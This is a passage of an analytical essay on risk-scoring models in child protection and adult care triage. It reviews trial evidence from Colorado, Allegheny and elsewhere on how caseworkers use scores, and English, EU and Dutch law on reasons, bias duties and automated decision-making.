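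The objection shows that councils should compare models with real supervisors, who cannot account for every judgement. A model is easier to examine in one respect, because a council can change one fact, run the model again and see exactly what effect the change has, as Rickman did with gender. A supervisor who has just read about Mrs Smith cannot read the same case about Mr Smith without remembering the first version.

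A supervisor can also revise her judgement in ways that a model built from weighted features cannot. If the boy's mother explains that the confirmed investigation concerned her sister, the supervisor can reconsider everything else she had assumed about the household, whereas the model will only subtract 0.8. A colleague can challenge her, and she can change her mind for a reason nobody anticipated. A badly chosen weight also affects every family the council scores, not just the cases one supervisor handles.

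If supervisors give poor reasons, the council should ask them for better ones and check their decisions against what later happens to the children. Their failings do not excuse the council from explaining a model, particularly when the council already holds much of the information that families lack, as in Colorado and New York.

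## What caseworkers do with a score

New York's agency and Allegheny County both answer critics of their models by saying that staff make the decisions. This is a good answer only if staff correct the model's mistakes more often than they add their own.

### Over-reliance, neglect and informed override

Over-reliance means following a score when evidence available to the worker shows it is wrong. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a digest of research, describes two errors that can result. In an error of commission, a worker acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by visiting a family because of records that she knows belong to someone else. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, perhaps after skimming a file with a low score.

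The opposite fault is neglect, where staff either do not look at the score or look at it but give it no weight. People who have seen a system make mistakes may stop trusting it even when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

An override is a decision that goes against the score. It is informed if the worker has a reason that concerns the child's safety and that the model could not take into account, such as a violent father moving back in yesterday.

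The number of overrides does not show whether they are informed. Suppose a model flags 100 families for a visit, 40 of which have a child in danger, and a supervisor strikes 30 families off the list. If she has no information beyond the model's data, about 12 of the 30 will have a child in danger, and the share among the remaining 70 will still be about 40%. If she knows more and only three of the 30 have a child in danger, the share among the remaining 70 rises to 53% with the same number of overrides.

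To improve on a model's score, a caseworker needs information the model lacks, enough time to consider it, and the authority to disagree. Without the information she can only guess. Without time she will tend to approve whatever is on the screen, and without authority she may follow a score she knows is wrong. A council could meet the legal test of human involvement and still catch few errors.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

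The best evidence on how staff use scores comes from the large Colorado county whose tool leaves out the current allegation. Three or four teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning to decide which new referrals to investigate. From 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a trial in which the teams could see scores for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

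In each meeting, one team member read out the caller's account. Another, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool, which showed either the scores or nothing, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool but did not require it. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of decisions where they could see one, and they may have looked at it more often, so it was uncommon for them to ignore it completely.

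To measure what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children, score hidden | Change with score visible | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
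| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Recorded as maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the six results meets that standard on its own. Injury admissions fell from 166 to about 132 per 1,000 children, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

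The result is stronger when the six measures are combined. Grimon and Mills weighted them equally in an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when staff could see the scores (p = 0.046). A standard deviation measures how widely children differ. The improvement was about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not, which was 0.46 standard deviations.

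The worst affected children seem to have benefited most. About 1.5% of the children whose scores staff could not see fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the index, compared with 0.6% of those whose scores staff could see, a difference of about 20 children. The p-value is 0.004, but the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance. They estimated from those 20 children that the tool saved at least $1.25 million in public costs, so the saving is as uncertain as the number of children. Introducing the tool and running it for two years cost about $280,000.

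### Different families, not more visits

Staff investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they could see a score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when scores were visible. If the tool reduced harm, it must have done so mainly by changing which families staff investigated within each range of scores.

Two findings support this explanation. Among children whom staff decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if staff had seen their scores. This suggests that staff had become better at recognising families who did not need a visit, although the result is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so they are unlikely to have simply looked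 harder at high-scoring children.

The meeting notes may help explain how the choices improved. With a score on the screen, teams were slightly more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from having to add up a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. However, the notes changed only slightly. A model trained to tell from them whether a team had access to the tool had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The trial also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted staff to think harder about a family's past.

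### How far to trust the Colorado result

The main statistical weakness is that Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of hospital visit before the trial, but not the index that combines them. Researchers who choose a formula afterwards can favour one that gives a good result, even without meaning to. Grimon and Mills tried several other formulas, and most gave similar results. The weakest result was a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.100, from counting each relevant hospital visit once.

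For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, staff tried to open the tool but could not because of a technical failure. These children fared about as well as those whose scores were hidden, which offers some reassurance that seeing the score was what helped. All six kinds of hospital visit also became less common, but they overlap, so they do not count as six independent results.

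The tool's designers were closely involved in the study. Vaithianathan's centre ran the scoring and gave the researchers the scores, the group assignments, support and feedback. A coding error at the centre disrupted the randomisation for a small number of children, which the researchers corrected for statistically. But the hospital records came from the state's hospital association, and neither the designers nor the caseworkers controlled them.

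It is harder to say whether the result would hold elsewhere. The county's median household income was about 15% above the national average, and 92% of its population was white. It investigated 30% of referrals, compared with about half nationally. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black. When staff could not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were about equal when staff could see them. The smallest groups in this comparison had just over 20 children each, so the finding is little more than a reason to do a larger study.

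Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, girls and boys, and Hispanic and other children also seemed to narrow by half or more, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result for the gaps, but Grimon and Mills later withdrew that result after tracing it to a problem with a statistical command.

### Staff with a score compared with the score alone

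Grimon and Mills simulated a group in which the algorithm alone chose which families to investigate. The trial could not have included such a group, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score and rules it out for others. They took the children whose scores staff had not seen, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share that staff chose.

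This produced four groups. Where the simulated choice matched what staff had done, either to investigate or not, the researchers already knew what happened to the child. The other two groups required assumptions:

- If staff had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
- If the algorithm would have investigated a child whom staff had passed over, they subtracted an assumed benefit of a visit from the harm the child had suffered. They repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

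These assumptions favour the algorithm. Under them, cancelling a visit does no harm and adding one can only help, so the algorithm is bound to do at least as well as staff without scores. The useful comparison is with staff who had the scores. They did slightly better than the simulated algorithm unless a visit reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between children who entered care and those who did not. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract claims that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The simulation supports only the weaker conclusion that staff with scores did about as well as an algorithm under assumptions that favour it.

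The comparison of who gets investigated is clearer, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about the benefit of a visit. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families than staff investigated without it.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made investigation the default for high scores, as Allegheny does. Among children in band 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the scores, and about 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw the scores had apparently found most of the children a default would have caught, so a default would have led to many more investigations for little gain. It might do much more good in a county where staff ignored high scores.

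### Caseworkers who explained the score away

A study of another Colorado county is less encouraging. Douglas County has a similar tool, built by the same designers, and let researchers video its screening meetings soon after introducing it. Wildeman and his co-authors analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the scores.

In the transcripts, when a score matched what a team had already decided, the team took it as confirmation and moved on without questioning it. Scores in the middle of the range had little effect. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. The tool displayed the chance of removal for each score, which could have helped staff interpret a 12, but they discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

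When a score contradicted a team's view, members usually blamed the tool's reliance on history and lack of context, or said that it gave too much weight to alcohol. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the referrals. The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team planning to close a report of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and looked again at unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led staff to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the child.

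Some of these overrides look well informed. Staff closed four referrals because the family already had a social worker or a parent had been sent to a substance abuse counsellor, which the score could not reflect. In another case they reasoned that the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, with whom the child did not stay overnight, but not the new step-parent with whom the child was temporarily living. Other explanations were guesses. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials. Several expected parents' criminal records to raise the score although the model did not use them, so they could not reliably tell which of the facts they knew were missing from the score.

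The researchers did not follow what happened to the children, so the transcripts do not show whether the teams' decisions were right. The lack of an association between the decisions and the scores is not evidence of failure either, since there was hardly any association in the Colorado trial, and harm seems to have fallen there. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them, and their habits may have changed as they became used to the tool.

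The two counties showed staff the score at different times, which could explain a good deal about their results. In the trial county, staff saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated, so it could influence what they discussed. In Douglas County, staff were told to form a view before opening the tool. By then a score could only confirm or challenge their decision, and people tend to defend decisions they have just made. This complicates the advice that a supervisor should record her view before she sees a score. Doing so keeps her judgement independent but may make her less willing to learn from the score. Neither Colorado study compared the two orders directly.

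### When the score itself was wrong

Some time after Allegheny County introduced its tool, it discovered that a technical fault was feeding wrong values into the model, so staff had been seeing miscalculated scores for some referrals. Because the correct scores could be worked out later, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to test whether staff relied too heavily on the tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

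Staff could not see the correct score, but they had the caller's allegation, which the first version of the tool did not use. This gave them some independent way to notice that a score seemed wrong. The test was fairly gentle because most of the errors were mild. It is weak evidence of what staff would do with a badly wrong score, or in an office where they had only the score.

According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the same study found that a larger share of investigated families received services after the county introduced the tool. The report concludes that people and the tool together did better than either alone, but this evidence is too weak to show that. Staff decide who gets services, so the increase may reflect their own expectations of high-scoring families. There was also no group of referrals decided by the score alone for comparison.

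*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the same fault, found no evidence that experienced workers compensated for the errors better than their colleagues, so it gives no support for relying on them to catch bad scores. Senior workers were, however, far more likely than others to investigate a referral with the same score and similar circumstances. A family's chance of a visit therefore depended partly on who took the call, even though everyone had the same tool.

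The study also found that, at most scores, staff investigated Black and White children at different rates. The researchers could explain the difference by other features of the referrals and by the scoring fault, which affected the two groups unequally. A council that audits its overrides by race would therefore first need to check that the scores were calculated correctly.

### What a narrower racial gap says about overrides

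Carnegie Mellon researchers compared Allegheny County's decisions with its tool's scores and described staff as reducing the tool's racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with updated county data.

Informed overrides could produce that result, but so could careless ones. Suppose a tool would select 60% of one group and 40% of another, and staff follow it in half of all cases and toss a coin in the rest. They will investigate 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, which halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10, even though they have learned nothing about any family. To credit staff with good judgement, researchers would need to show that the Black children staff chose not to investigate were safer than the score implied. Staff explained their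 reasoning in interviews for the original study, but people's later accounts are weak evidence of why they made a decision.

### Later trials and smaller effects

A second randomised trial also found benefits, though staff used the score differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, another US county, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave that group more services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no sign that racial disparities had widened.

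Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, while staff in the Colorado trial chose differently among families with similar scores. If both results are right, how closely decisions follow the score is a poor measure of whether staff are using it well. The outcome measured in Northampton, the number of reports, is also harder to interpret than hospital visits. Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but they may also reflect children in foster care having left the homes that people would otherwise have reported.

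Evidence from ordinary use is more modest. Because of a limitation in the case system, teams in a large county in the western United States could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to compare decisions on about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person in one referral. When staff could see scores, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive form of investigation. They treated higher-risk referrals much the same either way, and the effects faded over time.

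The Colorado trial lasted only 17 months, which is too short to rule out similar fading. The benefit was similar for children referred in each of the first three quarters of the trial but absent for those referred in the last. Grimon and Mills point out that the last group had less time to appear in hospital records. That may be the whole explanation, but staff may also have begun to lose interest in the scores.

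*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found an even smaller change across 121 counties in eight US states. Where agencies used such tools during investigations, the number of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%, mainly among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Staff may have made fewer unjustified findings against these families, or they may have missed some real harm. The count of confirmations does not show which.

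### A girl's death in Mie prefecture

In Japan, press coverage linked a four-year-old girl's death in 2023 to an AI tool in Mie prefecture, a regional government that runs its own child guidance centres. The official inquiry, published in March 2024 by the prefecture's committee for reviewing child abuse deaths, does not describe staff trusting an algorithm too much.

In February 2022, a nursery in the city of Tsu reported that the girl, then almost three, had bruises on both cheeks and both ears. She had told staff that her mother did it. Workers from the child guidance centre went to the home, spoke to the mother first, and stayed at the front door. They did not look at the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. The mother seemed to listen to their advice, and they decided not to take the girl into temporary custody.

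The centre had two aids for that decision, the prefecture's risk assessment sheet, which is a checklist that staff complete when considering custody, and an AI tool that found past cases with similar answers and reported how often staff had taken those children into custody. The committee does not give the percentage for this girl. It found that staff hardly used the AI result, which was normally not available until the next day. Log-in records showed no sign that the caseworker or her managers had checked it on the day. Staff used the tablets that carried the tool mainly to share photographs and records.

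The committee was more critical of how staff used the checklist. They had ticked "no" for items they had not checked. This would also have made the AI tool less reliable, because the tool compared cases by their answers on the same sheet. Each danger marked "no" without a check would have made the girl's case look more like milder ones, in which staff had probably taken children into custody less often. If the caseworker had looked at the percentage, she might have taken it as independent support for a decision based on her own incomplete form.

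Even a correct percentage would have shown only what staff had done in similar cases, not how much danger the girl was in.

Most of the failures the committee describes came later. The girl's caseworker changed in spring 2022, and plans for a home visit lapsed. She stopped attending nursery altogether in July. The nursery asked the centre for a home visit in August and appealed for help again in December, but the centre checked only that her older sister was going to school. In May 2023 the centre realised that its staff had not confirmed her safety for about ten months. She died on 26 May, and the police arrested her mother in June.

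The committee thought that a caseworker who had seen the girl in December 2022 might have noticed signs of neglect. It therefore mainly recommended seeing children in person, reassessing them when circumstances change, and handing cases over properly. It did not blame the AI tool for the death. It said such a tool could become useful with more data, a better system and training, but offered no evidence that this one would have led to a different decision.

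### Conditions for a useful check

The good and bad results differ most clearly in what staff knew beyond the score. In the Colorado trial, the teams had the new allegation and knew that the tool did not have it. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the score as a summary of history. In Douglas County, many staff were unsure what went into the score. In Mie, the AI result came from the caseworker's own answers, so it could not have alerted her to something she had failed to check.

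Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information out of a model may help, because staff then have a clear task of their own. But a model that ignores the allegation will rank some referrals badly. The Los Angeles tool and the second version of Allegheny's include allegations, and nobody has tested which design leads to better decisions by staff.

Timing is the next most likely condition. The score helped when it arrived during the discussion, seldom changed minds when it came after a team had formed a view, and was practically useless in Mie, where it came the next day. Staff also need time to think about the score. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, including reading the records and the caller's report. An office that bought a score to halve that time would remove the discussion that seems to have made the score useful in Colorado.

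The evidence on how much authority a score should have over staff is more mixed. Staff in the Colorado trial could disregard the tool without penalty, and harm seems to have fallen. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score", a worry that could push staff to rely on the score too much. But Allegheny's default for high scores, which limits staff discretion, appears to have narrowed a racial gap. A default is easier to justify if staff can still override it by recording a reason, and if the council has evidence that staff had been overlooking high-scoring children who came to harm.

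Working in groups may also help, because a colleague can question both the score and the reasons for ignoring it. However, the trial county always used teams, and the reduction in harm did not differ significantly between larger and smaller teams.

All these comparisons are between places that differ in many other ways. A council could get better evidence by having half its teams, chosen at random, see the score before their discussion and the other half after it. It should also follow the children whom staff left unvisited despite a high score. If those children later come to no more harm than the average referred child, staff probably had good reasons for overriding the score. If they are injured much more often, as in Colorado when the scores were hidden, staff are missing something they could have learned from the score.

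## Reasons, notice and the right to challenge a ranking

Some of the strongest legal protections against automated decisions apply only when no person had a real part in the decision. For almost any ranking, a council can argue that a supervisor made the decision by choosing whom to visit. If courts always accepted that argument, councils could use a score to determine who gets help first without anyone having to justify it.

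Two examples from England show how far the answer applies. The first is the mother of the hungry four-year-old in the earlier example, whose risk score wrongly counts an investigation that concerned her sister. Suppose her family ranks 84th out of 1,000 referrals, a supervisor reads the nursery's report, and a social worker visits. The second is Mr Evans, who has asked for a care assessment because his wife can no longer lift him. A model ranks him 540th of 600 people waiting. The council assesses 30 people a week from the top of the list, so he will wait about 18 weeks, or longer if new arrivals rank above him. Nobody has read his file or told him that a model ranked him.

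The mother knows the council has acted and can ask the social worker why, but Mr Evans probably thinks he is in an ordinary queue.

### Public-law duties behind any ranking

English judges can review how a council reaches its decisions, whatever tools it uses, but they do not require public bodies to give reasons for every decision. In *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, the House of Lords held that fairness can require reasons when a decision matters greatly to someone who cannot otherwise tell whether to challenge it. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the Lords held that reasons must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did. A letter telling a mother only that her score was high would not meet that standard.

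Parliament has added duties at particular stages. Under the Care Act 2014, a council that finds an adult has care needs must give the adult a written record of whether those needs qualify for support, and why. Mr Evans gets that record only after his assessment, and the Act sets no deadline for the assessment.

Councils must also be willing to consider exceptions to their policies. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25, so a company that had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each got no grant for them. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A council may therefore have a policy of starting with the highest scores. But if Mr Evans telephones to say that his wife has injured her back, and staff reply that they cannot change the list, the council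 is probably acting unlawfully. Allegheny County's default, which a supervisor can override by recording a reason, is much closer to the policy the Lords allowed.

A decision-maker must also consider the relevant facts and take reasonable steps to find them out, as the Lords held in *Tameside* (1976). The Colorado tool leaves out what the caller has just alleged. An English council that chose its visits by such a score alone would ignore the most relevant fact it had. Under the same principle, it must disregard irrelevant facts, which might include the length of past telephone calls.

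Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, which can require them to check their software for bias. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, which had scanned crowds with facial recognition software. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it found a breach because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software did not work less well for people of a particular race or sex. The judges found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but held that this did not release the force from its duty, which it could not delegate.

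South Wales Police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges found this insufficient, partly because people make mistakes too and partly because the duty concerns the process a public body follows before it relies on a tool. So a council that buys a risk model cannot answer questions about bias by citing the supplier's contract or its own supervisors' checks. But the duty has limits. A council that tests its model, finds a gap between groups and seriously considers what to do about it may have complied even if the gap remains. Poverty affects many scores, but it is not a protected characteristic.

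These duties apply to both people in the example, but they are hard to enforce. Judges are reluctant to tell a council how to share out scarce staff, and a successful claimant usually wins only a fresh decision. A claimant must normally start a case promptly and within three months, and Mr Evans might not discover the ranking in that time. He could complain about the delay to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman for free, but he would be doing so without knowing what had caused it.

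### The automated-decision rules since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with new Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The old article generally prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they had serious effects. The data protection regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

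The new articles define a "significant decision" as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and a solely automated decision as one made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as a risk score does. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, so both definitions could change without a new Act.

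If a decision is both significant and solely automated, the council must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained how it interprets the definitions in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under this guidance, the person involved should review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

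By this standard, the supervisor's part in the mother's case was probably meaningful, because the supervisor read the nursery's report and could have decided against a visit. Her part would not have been meaningful if she had approved the model's top 100 in a batch.

Nobody was involved in Mr Evans's case. The regulator's guidance counts against any argument by the council that leaving him on the list was not a decision. The ICO gives "decision" a broad meaning, which includes an outcome that influences what an organisation does. Its closest example, in *What is ADM?* (2026), is a hospital that uses software to predict patients' risk and sort them by urgency. If staff have no meaningful involvement in that triage, it counts as automated decision-making.

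The council could argue more convincingly that a particular delay was not significant. Two extra days would hardly affect most people, but 18 weeks could do lasting harm to a man nobody can safely lift. The ICO lists access to health care and essential public services among the effects that may be significant. It advises organisations that cannot reliably tell who is seriously affected to give everyone the safeguards, which for a waiting list means telling everyone on it about the ranking.

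A council could try to avoid the rules by having someone review each person's place on the list. At five minutes each, 600 reviews would take 50 hours, and the council would have to repeat them whenever the model re-ranked the list. Accepting that the rules apply and putting the safeguards in place would take less work.

The draft is less clear about checklists. Under the ICO's approach, software that just applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's system that accepts only certain payment cards, is not making a decision of its own. A computerised ten-item checklist might fall outside the rules on that reasoning, although the ICO also states that automated decisions need not involve complex algorithms. A points total that evaluates a family seems closer to the hospital's risk prediction than to the payment-card rule, but the draft has no example that settles it.

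### Health data and rights outside the new rules

The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive information such as health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Under Article 22B, a significant decision that relies even partly on such data may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest condition applies. In the second case, the decision must also be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract. Mr Evans's diagnosis is health data. He could hardly consent freely while he depends on the council for help, so the council would have to show that the law authorised this way of deciding. It is unclear whether a general duty to assess adults is sufficient authority. The 2025 Act has therefore given lenders much more freedom than social services.

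The mother gets none of the four safeguards if the supervisor's part in the decision was meaningful. She still has ordinary data protection rights. The right to have inaccurate data corrected is the most useful here, because it applies whoever took the decision. She can also ask for a copy of her data, though councils may withhold social work records when disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London boroughs' joint technology office, advises that many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of transparency and human review. It describes the old Article 22 as current law, so councils need to read it alongside the new text.

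The official guidance on these points is still unfinished. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the regulator then expected to finish in the summer. The ICO's *Technology* page now gives "Winter 2026", and the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the government department DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

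The ICO has reason to concentrate on human involvement, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) says the ICO also took the view, in its advertising report, that some human involvement does not necessarily put a decision outside the rules on automated decision-making.

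### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same excuse in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

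The German court that referred the case pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in the law. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes from the judgment. In its press summary the CJEU described such scoring as prohibited in principle, so in the EU it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a law that authorises it with suitable protections.

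Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges took their account of lenders' behaviour from the German court. The test therefore depends on evidence about what people do with a score. If a council's staff work down a list until their time runs out, every case with a low score goes unassessed that week. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, staff investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see the scores, so the score could hardly count as the decision.

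The ruling may not carry over to English councils, for two reasons. First, SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a council that runs its own model both produces and uses the score, so it cannot claim that another organisation holds the explanation. Second, CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts, though judges may consider them. An English judge might still reach a similar result, because how far profiling produced the decision also matters under the new UK test.

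### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU considered the content of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

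An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to have much more information, including the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

The CJEU instead held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A complicated formula would not meet that standard, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs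 the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This is a sensible standard for families. The mother could do little with 400 weights, but it would help her to know that one investigation had nearly doubled her estimated risk. The Vienna expert's list is more useful for checking whether the council applied its model consistently, which requires the formula and a set of other scores. A regulator or an independent analyst could do that check for everyone in the ranking.

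In England, the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), similarly states that a privacy notice about the system in general is not enough. The organisation should tell the person which factors contributed to their result, whether profiling was involved, whether data from another organisation influenced the result, and how to challenge it. Whoever reviews a challenge must consider the original data together with any new evidence and be able to change the outcome.

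### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

A right to request an explanation does not help people who do not know they have been ranked. This was one of the main problems with SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system that a court halted in 2020. SyRI combined records from many public bodies, including data on work, benefits, debts and housing, and compared them with a model of fraud risk. If someone looked suspicious, the government could send a risk report to the relevant authority, such as a city council, which then decided whether to investigate.

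The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a risk report did not in itself change anyone's legal position. But it held that a report had a significant effect on a person's private life, and so it judged the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights without deciding whether a report was an automated decision. This reasoning offers another way to challenge a ranking when an authority argues that a person takes the final decision.

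The government had published neither the model nor the indicators it used, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the government's description of how SyRI worked, or tell whether the links SyRI drew rested on prejudice. That risk was serious because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. No one had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even that a report about them existed, so they had no practical way to defend themselves. The court concluded that the law behind SyRI was too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance.

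The judgment did not rule out risk models with better safeguards. Article 8 also applies in Britain, through the Human Rights Act 1998. An English lawyer could therefore use the same reasoning against a system that searched linked records and scored families without telling them, as Hackney's did. The argument would be weaker against a tool that only ranked referrals the council already had to read.

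### Which rankings the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It does not apply to English councils' own services, but it will apply to those of Dutch councils. Its list of high-risk uses covers some kinds of triage much more clearly than others.

| Ranking | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies for welfare or care services | High-risk |
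| Emergency calls and the dispatch of emergency services | High-risk |
| Police scores for the risk of becoming a victim of crime | High-risk |
| Order of assessment on a care waiting list | Unclear |
| Child protection referrals | Unclear |
| Restaurant inspections | Not on the list |

Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored welfare applications, would probably have counted as high-risk because it helped decide who received a benefit. A ranking of child protection referrals is harder to classify as high-risk, because a visit is not a benefit that the family has applied for and most referrals are not emergency calls. A waiting-list model fits the category better if a low rank in effect denies someone a service, but lawyers could argue that the rank affects only when the person receives it.

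If a use is on the list, a council cannot avoid the duties by saying that the score only helps prepare for a human decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but not those that profile people, as a personal risk score does.

The Act adds two rights for people in covered cases. The council must tell them that it is using a high-risk system, and anyone seriously harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Both rights apply even when the system only assists and a person makes the final decision, which closes much of the gap in ordinary data protection law. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so for now people in the Netherlands must rely on the GDPR and human rights law.

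### Care budgets in Idaho

American courts have addressed related problems under due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities challenged how Idaho's state health department set their care budgets. The department used a formula fitted to past records. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and their notices did not explain why. The department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

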